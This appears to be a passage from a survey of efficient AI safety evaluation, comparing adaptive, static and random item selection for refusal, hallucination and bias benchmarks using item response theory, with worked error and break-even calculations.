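Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive selection cuts the number of items by up to 99.9% on safety benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report cuts of 97% to 99%. Both figures are relative to the full suite, so they include what any short test would save. Both studies also compared well-chosen items with the same number of random ones and found much smaller gains.

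### Six benchmarks and ten new models at a time

Spagliardi and colleagues took the responses for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results. The data covered 82 models for AIR-Bench 2024 and 77 each for Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. All four benchmarks present harmful requests or hostile dialogues, and a judge model scores the responses.

The researchers themselves ran the other two benchmarks, SafetyBench and WMDP (Bio), on 29 models. Both are multiple-choice tests. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety. WMDP (Bio) asks about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a correct answer counts as unsafe. Neither shows whether a model refuses a harmful request, so the evidence on refusals comes from the first four benchmarks.

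For each benchmark, the researchers set aside ten models at random and used the remaining models to calibrate the items and choose the static subsets. They then gave the ten models short tests. They repeated this process 70 to 100 times with different splits. They measured rank recovery, the Spearman correlation between the short test's ranking of the ten models and the ranking by full-suite average.

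They treat a correlation of 0.90 as success, which is a fairly loose standard for ten models. If a short test put the safest model in fourth place and kept the others in order, the correlation would still be 0.93.

For each benchmark, the table gives the test length at which adaptive selection first reached 0.90 and the approximate length at which random selection caught up. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection never reached 0.90, so the longer length is where the researchers stopped.

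| Benchmark | Items in full suite | Items in short test | Adaptive | Best static subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| | | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | | 260 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| | | 17 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 68 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
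| | | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| | | 63 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | | 234 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Adaptive selection does much better than random selection on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, slightly better on WMDP, and no better on HarmBench. The most striking result is on AIR-Bench, where six of the 5,694 items rank the models at 0.91. The exact number of items is not certain, because Spagliardi and colleagues give a saving of 99.7% instead of 99.9% in the abstract on the ICML conference website, which corresponds to about 17 items instead of six.

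Most of adaptive selection's lead comes from picking informative items, and little from tailoring them to each model. On five of the six benchmarks, the best static subset came within 0.02 of adaptive selection or beat it at both lengths. This comparison favors static subsets, because a tester would not know in advance which of the five static procedures would do best. For example, Anchor Points was the best static procedure on HarmBench but reached only 0.77 with 51 items on Anthropic Red Team, where DISCO reached 0.91. Adaptive selection was more consistent across the benchmarks, except on SafetyBench.

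Scoring models by θ instead of by average score did not improve their ranking on random items. Spagliardi and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on AIR-Bench, but on WMDP the correlation with the full-suite average was 0.86 for the average score and 0.80 for θ. Hofmann and colleagues had found large gains from scoring random items by θ on ability benchmarks, but they were predicting a model's rank on a different benchmark. The target here is the full-suite average, which a short test's average resembles more closely than θ does.

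On AIR-Bench, random selection catches up with adaptive selection at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the bank has few steep items, so adaptive selection soon uses them up while random selection starts to include them by chance. The claim about random selection is hard to believe, because a random draw of 50 items contains, on average, only half an item from the steepest 1% of the bank. More likely, the models differ so much that a few dozen ordinary items are enough to rank them.

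### Why more items did not help on SafetyBench

On SafetyBench, random selection reaches 0.90 at about 556 items. At 3,000 items, random selection is at 0.97, while adaptive selection is still at 0.82. The order is reversed with very few items: at 19 items, selection based on item response theory scores about 0.71 and random selection about 0.46.

Adaptive selection was therefore no better at 68 items than IRT-based selection had been at 19. Random noise shrinks as a test gets longer, so it can't explain this result. The most likely cause is that the steep items rank new models differently from the rest of the bank.

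One possible reason is that the calibration used too few models. With ten models set aside, 19 were left for 11,435 items, so some items probably got high discrimination estimates by chance, and an adaptive test tends to select those items. The prior on discrimination was too wide to prevent this, since it treated values from about 0.14 to 7 as plausible.

Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured it in simulations with banks of 197 and 788 items and tests of 20 to 40 items. With small calibration samples, the adaptive test overstated its precision by up to 40% over wide ranges of ability. The problem grew with the ratio of bank size to test length. Their smallest calibration sample had 500 people, and their largest bank was 39 times as long as the test. The SafetyBench data covered 19 models, and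 the bank was 168 times as long as a 68-item test.

But luck in estimating discriminations can't be the whole explanation, because DISCO doesn't use discriminations and still reached only 0.91 at 3,000 items. The items on which models disagree most may represent the full suite poorly. If they come mainly from one or two of its seven categories, a test made up of them would rank models by their knowledge of those categories. Narrow coverage of difficulty also seems to matter. When Spagliardi and colleagues drew a static subset equally from four levels of difficulty, rank recovery rose from 0.82 to 0.91 at 3,000 items and from 0.68 to 0.84 at 68 items, the best result of any method at that length.

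Two checks would help separate these explanations. The first is to compare the short test's θ with the θ from the whole bank instead of with the average score. If the two θs agree, the test works but measures something different from the average. The second is to calibrate on more models, which would be cheap, since Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP together.

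Testers can also reduce the risk in advance. Olea and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Testers can choose items by difficulty alone, start with nearly random items and give information more weight as the test goes on, or calibrate the bank twice and use one set of parameters to select items and the other to score them. Calibrating twice would be difficult with 19 models, because each calibration needs enough data of its own. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) instead averages each item's information over the plausible values of its parameters. This beat ordinary Fisher information in eight of ten configurations at every length from 100 items up, but neither method reliably beat random selection at recovering the full ranking.

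### Ten chosen items against ten random ones

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured score recovery, the error in predicting a model's full-suite score. They calibrated on three quarters of their models and tested the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. Their random tests are a demanding comparison because they used the same quotas for each benchmark as the chosen tests and the same fitted curve to convert results into full-suite scores. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the choice of items.

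With ten items, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% lower error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Its rank recovery on these three benchmarks was 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, its error was only 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

It helps to convert these percentages into items. The error of a random test shrinks roughly with the square root of its length, so if k adaptive items reduce the error by a share r, they are worth about

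k / (1 − r)²

random items. Ten adaptive items are then worth about 15 random ones at the low end (10 / 0.82²) and 23 at the high end (10 / 0.66²). Twenty-five adaptive items are worth 27 to 40. By this estimate, adaptive selection saves between two and 15 items per model on a single refusal benchmark. The rest of the 97% to 99% comes from giving a short test at all.

Adaptive selection saves more items on a mixture of benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight after reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that refusals raised the score. With 25 items, adaptive selection had 22% lower error than random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. The square-root rule predicts only 41, so the rule may understate the savings on single benchmarks as well. For rankings, adaptive selection reached 0.92 with 25 items, while random selection needed 75 to 100. Beyond 100 items, the two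 methods had nearly the same error.

Static tests did not always beat random selection. A static 25-item test of refusal strictness had an error of 0.047 and a rank recovery of 0.94, compared with 0.062 and 0.90 for random items. For contextual harm, the third trait that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.065 for the static test and 0.067 for random items. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, a static test did better than random selection with 10 to 50 items and worse with more.

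### Two answers for HarmBench

In a post about their paper, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that their efficiency results agree with the earlier study by Spagliardi and colleagues. The two studies do agree on the savings over full suites, but on HarmBench Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage for adaptive selection, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the two studies measured. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a short test has an error of 9 points. The correlation between the test's scores and the true ones is then about 0.91. Reducing the error by a quarter raises the correlation only to about 0.95. A clear reduction in error can therefore be hard to see in a ranking, particularly a ranking of ten models.

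Spagliardi and colleagues also calibrated HarmBench on fewer models, 67 from HELM Safety, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used well over 100, ranging from one billion parameters to about a trillion. More models give better estimates of item discrimination, which adaptive selection depends on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested more than 40 new models in each split, compared with ten for Spagliardi and colleagues, so noise was less likely to hide small differences between methods.

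The difference in item banks is a less convincing explanation. Spagliardi and colleagues used 400 items, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the 296 left after their screening. If the larger bank contained more uninformative items, random selection should have done worse on it, but it did better. The items missing from the smaller bank may differ in some other way, such as the kind of harm they involve.

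Nine random HarmBench items reached 0.88, which suggests that the models' scores are far apart, since it would be hard to rank models with similar scores using only a few items. Spagliardi and colleagues instead suggest that HarmBench is easy to shorten because the models vary little on it.

### How strong random selection is elsewhere

Studies of other benchmarks also find that random selection is hard to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared item-selection methods on 70 text, multimodal and agent benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, random selection had an average error of 3.5 points in the full-suite score over six test lengths. Three methods that use earlier models' responses to choose items had errors of 3.2, 3.7 and 6.5 points.

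Those methods were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had responses from only five earlier models to learn from. They improved considerably with responses from hundreds of models. But all the methods did worse than random selection when the new models differed from the earlier ones in score range, family or release date. Safety testers often face that situation, because the model they most want to test is usually the newest.

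Random selection has a weakness of its own. A draw may happen to contain easy items, which raises the scores of all models at once. For a large group of models, Ling and colleagues give the standard deviation of this common shift as

s = σ√r · √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

Here N is the number of items in the suite, k is the number in the short test, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and r is the average correlation between two models' results. With N = 5,000, k = 40, σ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, the shift has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Testing more models does not average out the shift, because they all get the same items, which may happen to be easier or harder than the full suite. The models' rankings mostly stay the same, since their scores move together.

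Their remedy, BestRand, needs a little preparation but no item response theory. The tester draws a pool of four times as many items as the planned test needs and runs five cheap models on it. The tester then draws 128 random tests from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' average scores are closest to those on the whole pool. On the text benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 3.5 points to 2.9, and it beat random selection under every change of model Ling and colleagues tried.

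A developer who tests successive versions of one system may gain even less from complex selection. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) followed a commercial AI agent whose benchmark had about 520 items. Methods that group similar items beat random selection at some lengths up to 100 items but did worse than it from 200 items on. Sorting the items by difficulty and sampling from each level worked best overall. One proposed reason is that versions of the same agent show fewer distinct patterns of responses than a varied group of models, so there is less to learn from their past results.

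Short tests of any kind are also unreliable for telling similar models apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared pairs of models instead of whole rankings. With ten items from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, no selection method correctly ordered models two points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random selection, did so more than 90% of the time. Ranking fairly similar models consistently often took about 250 items, by which point random selection was competitive.

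These are ability benchmarks, but the lesson also applies to a team checking whether retraining made its model slightly less safe. Six items that rank ten very different models at 0.91 could easily miss such a change.

### When calibration pays for itself

On AIR-Bench, 38 random items reach 0.93 for ranking the models, which saves 5,656 of the 5,694 responses per model without any calibration. Adaptive selection reaches 0.91 with six items, so it saves at most 32 more responses per model, and possibly fewer, because fewer than 38 random items might also reach 0.91.

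Calibration is not free. Random selection requires no record of earlier models' responses, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, points out. Adaptive selection on AIR-Bench used 82 models' responses to 5,694 items, or 466,908 responses. The number of new models needed to repay this is

responses used in calibration / items saved per model

which is 466,908 / 32, or about 14,600 models. The same calculation for all six benchmarks, using the test lengths in the first table, gives these results:

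| Benchmark | Responses used in calibration | Most items saved per model | Fewest new models to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 466,908 | 32 | 14,600 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77,000 | 209 | 370 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 36,917 | 156 | 240 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 7,700 | 43 | 180 |
| HarmBench | 30,800 | none | never |
| SafetyBench | 331,615 | none | never |

A few hundred models is realistic for a public leaderboard or a laboratory that tests many versions of a model during training, but not for an auditor who tests a dozen models a year. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 items, so most testers would do better to run all of it.

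A tester can collect fewer calibration responses by calibrating only part of the bank. Calibrating 500 random AIR-Bench items on 82 models would take 41,000 responses, and the break-even point would fall to about 1,300 models if adaptive testing saved as many items with the smaller bank. It would probably save fewer, because the smaller bank would contain fewer steep items.

If the responses already exist, however, nearly every item saved is a gain, even when testing only a handful of new models. Spagliardi and colleagues downloaded existing responses for four of their benchmarks, and their entire analysis took one to two hours on ordinary processors. The tester still has to use the original judge and scoring rule.

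Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory for evaluations that are costly and repeated often. Repetition is a good reason to use it, but a high price per response isn't one by itself, because it raises the cost of calibration as much as the value of the items saved. If people judged the responses at $5 each, saving 32 items would be worth $160 per model, but calibrating AIR-Bench at that price would cost $2.3 million, and the break-even point would still be 14,600 models.

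Adaptive selection is more worthwhile for expensive items when the calibration responses are free or much cheaper than the new ones. For example, a tester might calibrate with a judge model's verdicts, check that they agree with human verdicts, and then have people score the short tests. Truong and colleagues note that grading a large benchmark can take hundreds of hours of human work or cost thousands of dollars with a strong judge model.

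At the other extreme, the $100 spent on SafetyBench and WMDP bought about 370,000 responses, or 37 for a cent. Adaptive selection saves 156 items on WMDP, or about four cents per model.

### A rule of thumb that predicts little

Spagliardi and colleagues propose dividing the standard deviation of the items' discriminations by their mean as a quick check of whether adaptive selection is worth trying. A high value of this ratio, the coefficient of variation, means that a few items have much higher discrimination than the rest, so finding them should help more. The table compares the ratio with the actual gain in rank recovery over random items, measured at the test length where adaptive selection first reached 0.90, or at 3,000 items for SafetyBench.

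| Benchmark | Coefficient of variation | Gain over random items |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Bio) | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | +0.18 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | +0.13 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | +0.16 |

The rule fits these benchmarks poorly. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.3, and the benchmark with the lowest ratio has the second-largest gain. Replacing the SafetyBench figure with the lead of 0.25 that IRT-based selection had at 19 items raises the correlation only to 0.2. Six benchmarks are too few to reject the rule, but these results give little reason to rely on it. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves name SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench as exceptions and call the ratio an incomplete guide.

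However, estimation error also spreads out the discrimination estimates. The two benchmarks with the highest ratios are the ones with only 29 models, so some of their apparent variety may be noise. Any such noise would lead an adaptive test to choose worse items.

The ratio also ignores difficulty. At the same discrimination, an item that a model has an even chance of passing gives about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of passing. Most items in SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team are easy for nearly all models. Avoiding those items should therefore help a great deal, even if every item had the same discrimination.

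The results for DISCO support this. DISCO selects items only by how evenly they divide the calibration models, and at the shorter test lengths it did as well as adaptive selection on both benchmarks. A tester with such a benchmark can get most of the benefit from a table of pass rates. The tester can decide more dependably whether to use adaptive selection by holding out some models and comparing it with random selection at the planned test length.

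### Models near the ceiling

The claim that θ separates the safest models rests mainly on Anthropic Red Team, where 67 models scored above 0.95 and their θ estimates range from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and their estimates also vary widely. No models scored above 0.95 on the other large benchmarks.

Whether such differences mean anything depends on the standard error. At the peak of the posterior, the slope s(θ) is zero, so

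θ = Σ a(x − P)

If every item had a discrimination of 1, the right side would equal the number of failures the curves predict minus the number observed. A model with one failure and an estimate of 6.06 would then have about seven predicted failures. Its information would be roughly 7 from the items plus 1 from the prior, so its standard error would be about 1/√8, or 0.35. For a model with 43 failures and an estimate of 1.19, the standard error would be about 0.15.

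The models at the two ends of the range therefore clearly differ, but the raw scores show that too, since chance is very unlikely to produce 43 failures for one model and one for another on the same 1,000 items. θ would be more useful if it could separate the models in between. The 67 models span 4.87 units, so neighbors are 0.07 apart on average. That is about half of the smaller standard error, so most neighbors could easily change places in a second test.

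Small differences also look larger at the top of the scale. With 1,000 identical items (a = 1, b = 0) and no prior, a model that fails one item gets an estimate of 6.9, and a model that fails three gets 5.8. The standard error of this 1.1 gap is about 1.2. The raw scores, 99.9% and 99.7%, make it easier to see that the models are practically tied.

Under a standard normal prior, about 12% of models would have an estimate above 1.19, but on Anthropic Red Team at least 87% do. The "nearly five standard units" between the extremes are therefore not standard deviations of this group of models. The adaptive test also starts at θ = 0, well below most models' estimates, so its first items are probably too easy for them. That may be one reason it needs 51 items on this benchmark. Starting at the average estimate of the calibration models would be a simple improvement.

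Spagliardi and colleagues could test their claim with the data they have. They could split the 1,000 items in half, estimate θ for the 67 models on one half, and check whether θ predicts failures on the other half better than the raw score does.

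## Measuring hallucination

A model can state a falsehood for several unrelated reasons, so hallucination is less uniform than refusal, where nearly every benchmark item rewards the same behavior. This matters for a short test, which works only if a model's response to one item helps predict its responses to the others.

### Three ways to state a falsehood

A model may repeat a false claim that many people believe, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The usual test for this is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions published in 2021. Li and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both still used it in 2026. In January 2025 its makers published a new multiple-choice version with two options per question, because models could do well on the old one by spotting the option that differed from the rest.

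A model may also invent an answer when it never learned the fact, such as the opening date of an obscure bridge. SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, tests for this with 1,000 short factual questions, selected from OpenAI's older SimpleQA and cleaned up. A judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

A model may also contradict a document the user supplied, for instance by reporting a profit where the accounts show a loss. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which reached its second version in December 2025, gives the model a long document and a request, and judge models check whether the document supports the whole response. The judges also reject responses that don't properly address the request, since a model could otherwise pass by saying very little.

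### Shared trait or scattered facts

Questions about obscure facts probably have the least in common. A model that can give the date a certain bridge opened may be unable to name the winner of a certain chess tournament. Larger models recall more facts overall, so there is some shared trait, but whether a model learned a particular fact also depends on what its training text happened to include.

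These accidents flatten the item response curves. Suppose luck adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3, to the exponent a(θ − b) for each model and item. Averaged over that luck, an item with a discrimination of 2 behaves like one with a discrimination of about 1, and its peak information falls by roughly three quarters. An adaptive test has few good items to choose from if the whole bank is like this. The items may still all reflect a model's readiness to guess, since a model that makes up one answer instead of admitting ignorance probably does so elsewhere too.

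When the user supplies a document containing the facts, the model's answers should depend less on what it learned in training. These items are therefore more likely to measure the same trait, something like careful reading. But longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 99% chance of being supported by the document, a response with five claims passes 95% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 67% of the time. The test then partly measures brevity, unless the tester fixes the length or counts errors per claim.

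A tester would have to check these expectations by calibrating such a bank. Of the three benchmarks, only TruthfulQA appears in the adaptive tests by Hofmann and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

TruthfulQA's items have a good deal in common. When Li and colleagues split them at random into two halves, the models ranked almost identically on both, with a correlation of 0.98 for raw scores and 0.99 for θ. That could not happen if every item tested an isolated fact. However, their final bank had only 627 items, because their filters removed items that nearly every model passed and items whose results correlated only weakly with the total score.

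TruthfulQA's remaining items also fit a single trait less well than those of the four ability benchmarks in the same study. Their misfit index was 0.069, compared with 0.044 to 0.060 for the others, and analysts usually want it below 0.06. After accounting for the trait, Li and colleagues found that 2.1% of TruthfulQA item pairs, or about 4,100, still had a correlation above 0.2, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% on the other benchmarks. Some of these pairs may be two questions about the same misconception, which an adaptive test would count as separate evidence.

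Adding more traits doesn't clearly solve the problem. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with two to five traits for each of their benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and found that the extra traits didn't consistently improve the fit.

### Early attempts to shorten TruthfulQA

The first large efforts used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combined the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with five ability benchmarks.

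Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) built *metabench* from the results of more than 5,000 models. For each benchmark, they drew 10,000 random subsets of items and kept a set of 350 that predicted the full score well. They then fitted item response models to these items, divided the ability scale into bands and took the most informative item from each band. This left 154 items for TruthfulQA.

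The 154 items predicted the full TruthfulQA score with an RMSE of 1.56 points out of 100, compared with 1.70 for the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. The gap is small, but a single random subset would probably have a larger error than the best of 10,000.

When Kipnis and colleagues added the results from the five shortened ability benchmarks, the error for TruthfulQA fell to 1.10, so scores in subjects such as mathematics and science helped to predict truthfulness. A single factor also explained 79% of the variance in the six trait estimates. TruthfulQA therefore seems to measure general ability to a considerable extent on this leaderboard, which makes success in shortening it weaker evidence about hallucination than it looks.

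Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, worked with 395 models and 100 items per benchmark. They grouped items with similar item response parameters and took one item from each group, weighted by the size of the group. They also introduced p-IRT, the formula that fills in the unused items from the calibrated curves, and combined it with the weighted average:

estimate = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × p-IRT score

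λ = e² / (σ²/n + e²)

Here n is the number of items used, σ² is the variance of the responses, and e is the typical error of the curves' predictions. If e is 0.03 and σ² is 0.2, λ is 0.31 for 100 random items and 0.69 for 500. The estimate therefore shifts from relying mostly on the curves to relying mostly on the responses as more items are used. Maia Polo and colleagues divide σ² by four for the grouped items, which give a less noisy average. The average error was about two points across the benchmarks they studied.

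Li and colleagues later compared these subsets with their own adaptive test, ATLAS, on 516 models that they had kept out of calibration. The results for TruthfulQA were:

| Test | Items | Average error in θ | Average error in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.103 | 2.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.145 | 2.5 |
| metabench, first version | 154 | 0.084 | 1.7 |
| metabench, second version | 136 | 0.072 | 2.1 |
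| ATLAS, target standard error 0.1 | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| ATLAS, target standard error 0.3 | 30 | 0.071 | 2.3 |

ATLAS estimates θ most accurately and uses the fewest items. A set of 100 random items estimates the score slightly better than either version of ATLAS, but uses two to three times as many items. By the square-root rule, about 83 random items would match ATLAS's error of 2.3 points, so using 30 adaptive items instead would save about 53. The tinyBenchmarks subset estimates both θ and the score less accurately than random items do.

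Hofmann and colleagues report separate TruthfulQA results for models in training, using 100 items. Their measure of how much the results fluctuated from one version of a model to the next was 18.1 with random items and average scores, 15.1 with random items and trait estimates, and 9.8 with adaptive selection. They also measured how consistently the results moved in one direction over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.43, 0.63 and 0.71 for the same three methods. A higher value on this second measure is not necessarily better, because a model can become less truthful in one phase of training and more truthful in the next, and an accurate test should show both changes.

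For measuring hallucination, the most important check is whether a short TruthfulQA test predicts truthfulness elsewhere. The researchers ran similar checks for reasoning and common sense, but could not run this one because their collection had no second benchmark of truthfulness.

### Twenty-five items in 2026

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported results for a static 25-item test of truthfulness. It drew on TruthfulQA and on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, because their three-factor analysis had grouped the two together. On new models, the test compared with random items as follows:

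| Measure | Chosen items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Rank recovery, truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| RMSE, TruthfulQA alone | 0.052 | 0.065 |

By the square-root rule, the 25 chosen items give about the same error as 34 random ones. The improvement in ranking looks much larger than that difference, probably because models are so close together in truthfulness that a small reduction in error puts many more pairs in the right order.

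Their refusal test supports this explanation. It had a larger error (0.047) but much better rank recovery (0.94). These figures imply, roughly, that the standard deviation of the models' scores is about 7 points for truthfulness and 14 for refusal strictness. If so, a truthfulness test needs about half the error of a refusal test to rank models equally well, and therefore about four times as many items of the same quality.

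Adaptive selection seems to add little. With 25 adaptive items, rank recovery for the average of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the static test.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues pooled all eight benchmarks into one test with the same number of items, rank recovery for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. The pooled test had fewer TruthfulQA items, and the refusal items that replaced them provided little information about truthfulness, since refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. The metabench results were the opposite because the other benchmarks there measured abilities that correlated with TruthfulQA scores.

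The near-zero correlation also means that a developer who makes a model stricter can't assume it will hallucinate less, and has to test for that separately. But trait estimates from AHB, which belongs to the refusal factor, had a correlation of −0.56 with those from TruthfulQA, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with 134 models. AHB must therefore measure something besides general strictness that is negatively related to what TruthfulQA measures.

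### Why "truthfulness" is a weak label

The meaning of a factor depends on the benchmarks that define it, and only two define this one. Do-Not-Answer includes some prompts that invite misinformation, so some overlap with truthfulness is plausible, but most of its prompts are about other harms. Its trait estimates correlate at 0.52 with TruthfulQA's, so each accounts for only about 27% of the variance in the other.

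Scoring TruthfulQA is also a problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the models write out their answers and used BLEURT-20 to rate how similar these were to reference answers. In the usual setup, an answer passes if it resembles a true reference more than a false one. But a correct answer can closely resemble a false reference. "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" differs by only a few words from "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". A correct answer that opens with a long explanation may resemble neither reference. BLEURT-20 captures meaning better than a count of shared words does, but verdicts on about a quarter of the items still changed between repeated runs.

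The factor could therefore reflect a style of answering rather than truthfulness. A model that writes careful, qualified sentences may resemble the true references on TruthfulQA and also satisfy the classifier that scores Do-Not-Answer. It would help to rescore the stored TruthfulQA answers with a judge that checks whether the claims are true, and to add a benchmark such as SimpleQA Verified to the factor analysis. If the factor is truthfulness, the new benchmark should load on it, and Do-Not-Answer may well no longer do so.

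### Right, wrong or no answer

Even a perfect judge can't measure hallucination well if it has to choose between pass and fail, because a model can also decline to answer. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 350 | 50 |
| Model B | 600 | 100 | 300 |

Models A and B both answer 60% of the questions correctly, but A gives false answers to 35% and B to 10%. They decline the rest. If declining counts as a failure, both score 60%, despite the difference in false answers. If declining counts as a pass, A scores 65% and B scores 90%, but a model that declines every question scores 100%.

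Partial credit is a common compromise. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a false answer costs k points, A gets 600 − 350k and B gets 600 − 100k. With k = 1, the totals are 250 and 500. The penalty also determines when a model should answer. A model with a probability p of being right gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive if

p > k / (1 + k)

If k = 1, the model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if k = 4, when it is more than 80% sure. The tester should state the penalty in the prompt, since otherwise the score partly depends on how well the model guesses the penalty.

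A single total is still awkward for item response theory. Maia Polo and colleagues convert graded scores to pass or fail, choosing a cut-off that keeps the overall average about the same. Since every declined question gets the same score, they are all counted as passes or all as fails, and declining is again not recorded as a separate outcome.

### An item response model with three outcomes

Zhuang and colleagues mention two extensions of item response theory that could help, the graded response model and models with several traits. The graded response model puts the outcomes in order, with a false answer at the bottom, declining in the middle and a right answer at the top. It gives each item two difficulties, b₁ < b₂:

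P(right) = σ(a(θ − b₂))

P(right or declined) = σ(a(θ − b₁))

The general formula for Fisher information adds up the squared slope of each outcome's probability, divided by that probability:

I(θ) = Σ (dPₖ/dθ)² / Pₖ

With two outcomes, this reduces to the familiar a²P(1 − P).

The graded model can't describe models A and B. It has only one trait, θ, so two language models with the same expected accuracy on the same items must have the same θ, and therefore the same expected rate of false answers. For instance, on an item with a = 2, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 0, any language model with a 60% chance of being right has an 8% chance of giving a false answer.

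A second trait solves this. Let η be a model's readiness to answer and θ the reliability of the answers it does give. Each item then has two curves:

Q = σ(c(η − d)), the chance that the model answers

P = σ(a(θ − b)), the chance that it is right if it answers

Here c and d are the discrimination and difficulty of the decision to answer. The three outcomes have these probabilities:

right: QP

false: Q(1 − P)

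declined: 1 − Q

Model A answers 95% of the questions and is right on 63% of those. Model B answers 70% and is right on 86% of those. The false-answer rates are therefore 0.95 × 0.37 = 35% for Model A and 0.70 × 0.14 = 10% for Model B.

Each trait has its own information:

I(η) = c²Q(1 − Q)

I(θ) = Q · a²P(1 − P)

The second formula has an extra Q because a declined question gives no information about how reliable the model's answers are. For an item with a = c = 2 and P = 0.5, a model with a 90% chance of answering provides information of 0.36 about η and 0.90 about θ, while a model with a 30% chance provides 0.84 and 0.30. Measuring the reliability of a cautious model's answers therefore takes a longer test.

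The program also needs a single goal for choosing items, and the obvious one is a precise estimate of the false-answer rate. Let F be the predicted rate over the whole bank, and let F_η and F_θ be its slopes with respect to the two traits. With independent standard normal priors, the variance of F is approximately

F_η² / (1 + Σ I(η)) + F_θ² / (1 + Σ I(θ))

where the sums run over the items used so far. At each step, the program picks the item expected to reduce this total most. Early on, it might favor items that show whether the model guesses, and later ones that show how often its guesses are wrong.

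Existing 2PL software can calibrate such a bank. The tester fits one 2PL to whether each model answered, using all responses, and a second to whether its answers were correct, using only the questions it answered.

The second fit has a weakness, because a good model declines mainly when it would have been wrong. If the 300 questions that B declined were as easy as the others, the curves would predict that B could get about 257 of them right, which is hard to believe. A tester can check by asking B those questions again and requiring an answer. If B gets far fewer right than predicted, θ overstates its ability, although θ may still describe how far users can trust the answers B gives when it can decline. To predict what would happen if B declined less often, the tester would have to let Q depend on the model's chance of being right, which would make the two kinds of information harder to separate.

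All three adaptive tests that include TruthfulQA scored responses as pass or fail, so their findings can't show how many items a test with three outcomes (correct, incorrect and not attempted) would save. SimpleQA Verified would suit such a test because its judge already separates incorrect answers from questions that the model did not attempt.

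## Measuring unfair and biased answers

An examiner can often recognize a hallucination from one response, but detecting bias usually takes at least two. If a model assumes that Maria is the nurse and Tom is the surgeon, it may be relying on a stereotype or picking the first name in the text. Swapping the names distinguishes the two explanations. When asked who the nurse is, a model that relies on the stereotype answers "Maria" again, while one that picks the first name answers "Tom".

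### Pairs that differ only in the group

Many bias benchmarks contain pairs of items that are identical except for the group they mention. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CrowS-Pairs in which one sentence describes a discovery as unexpected from a female astrophysicist and the other says the same of a male one. A model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

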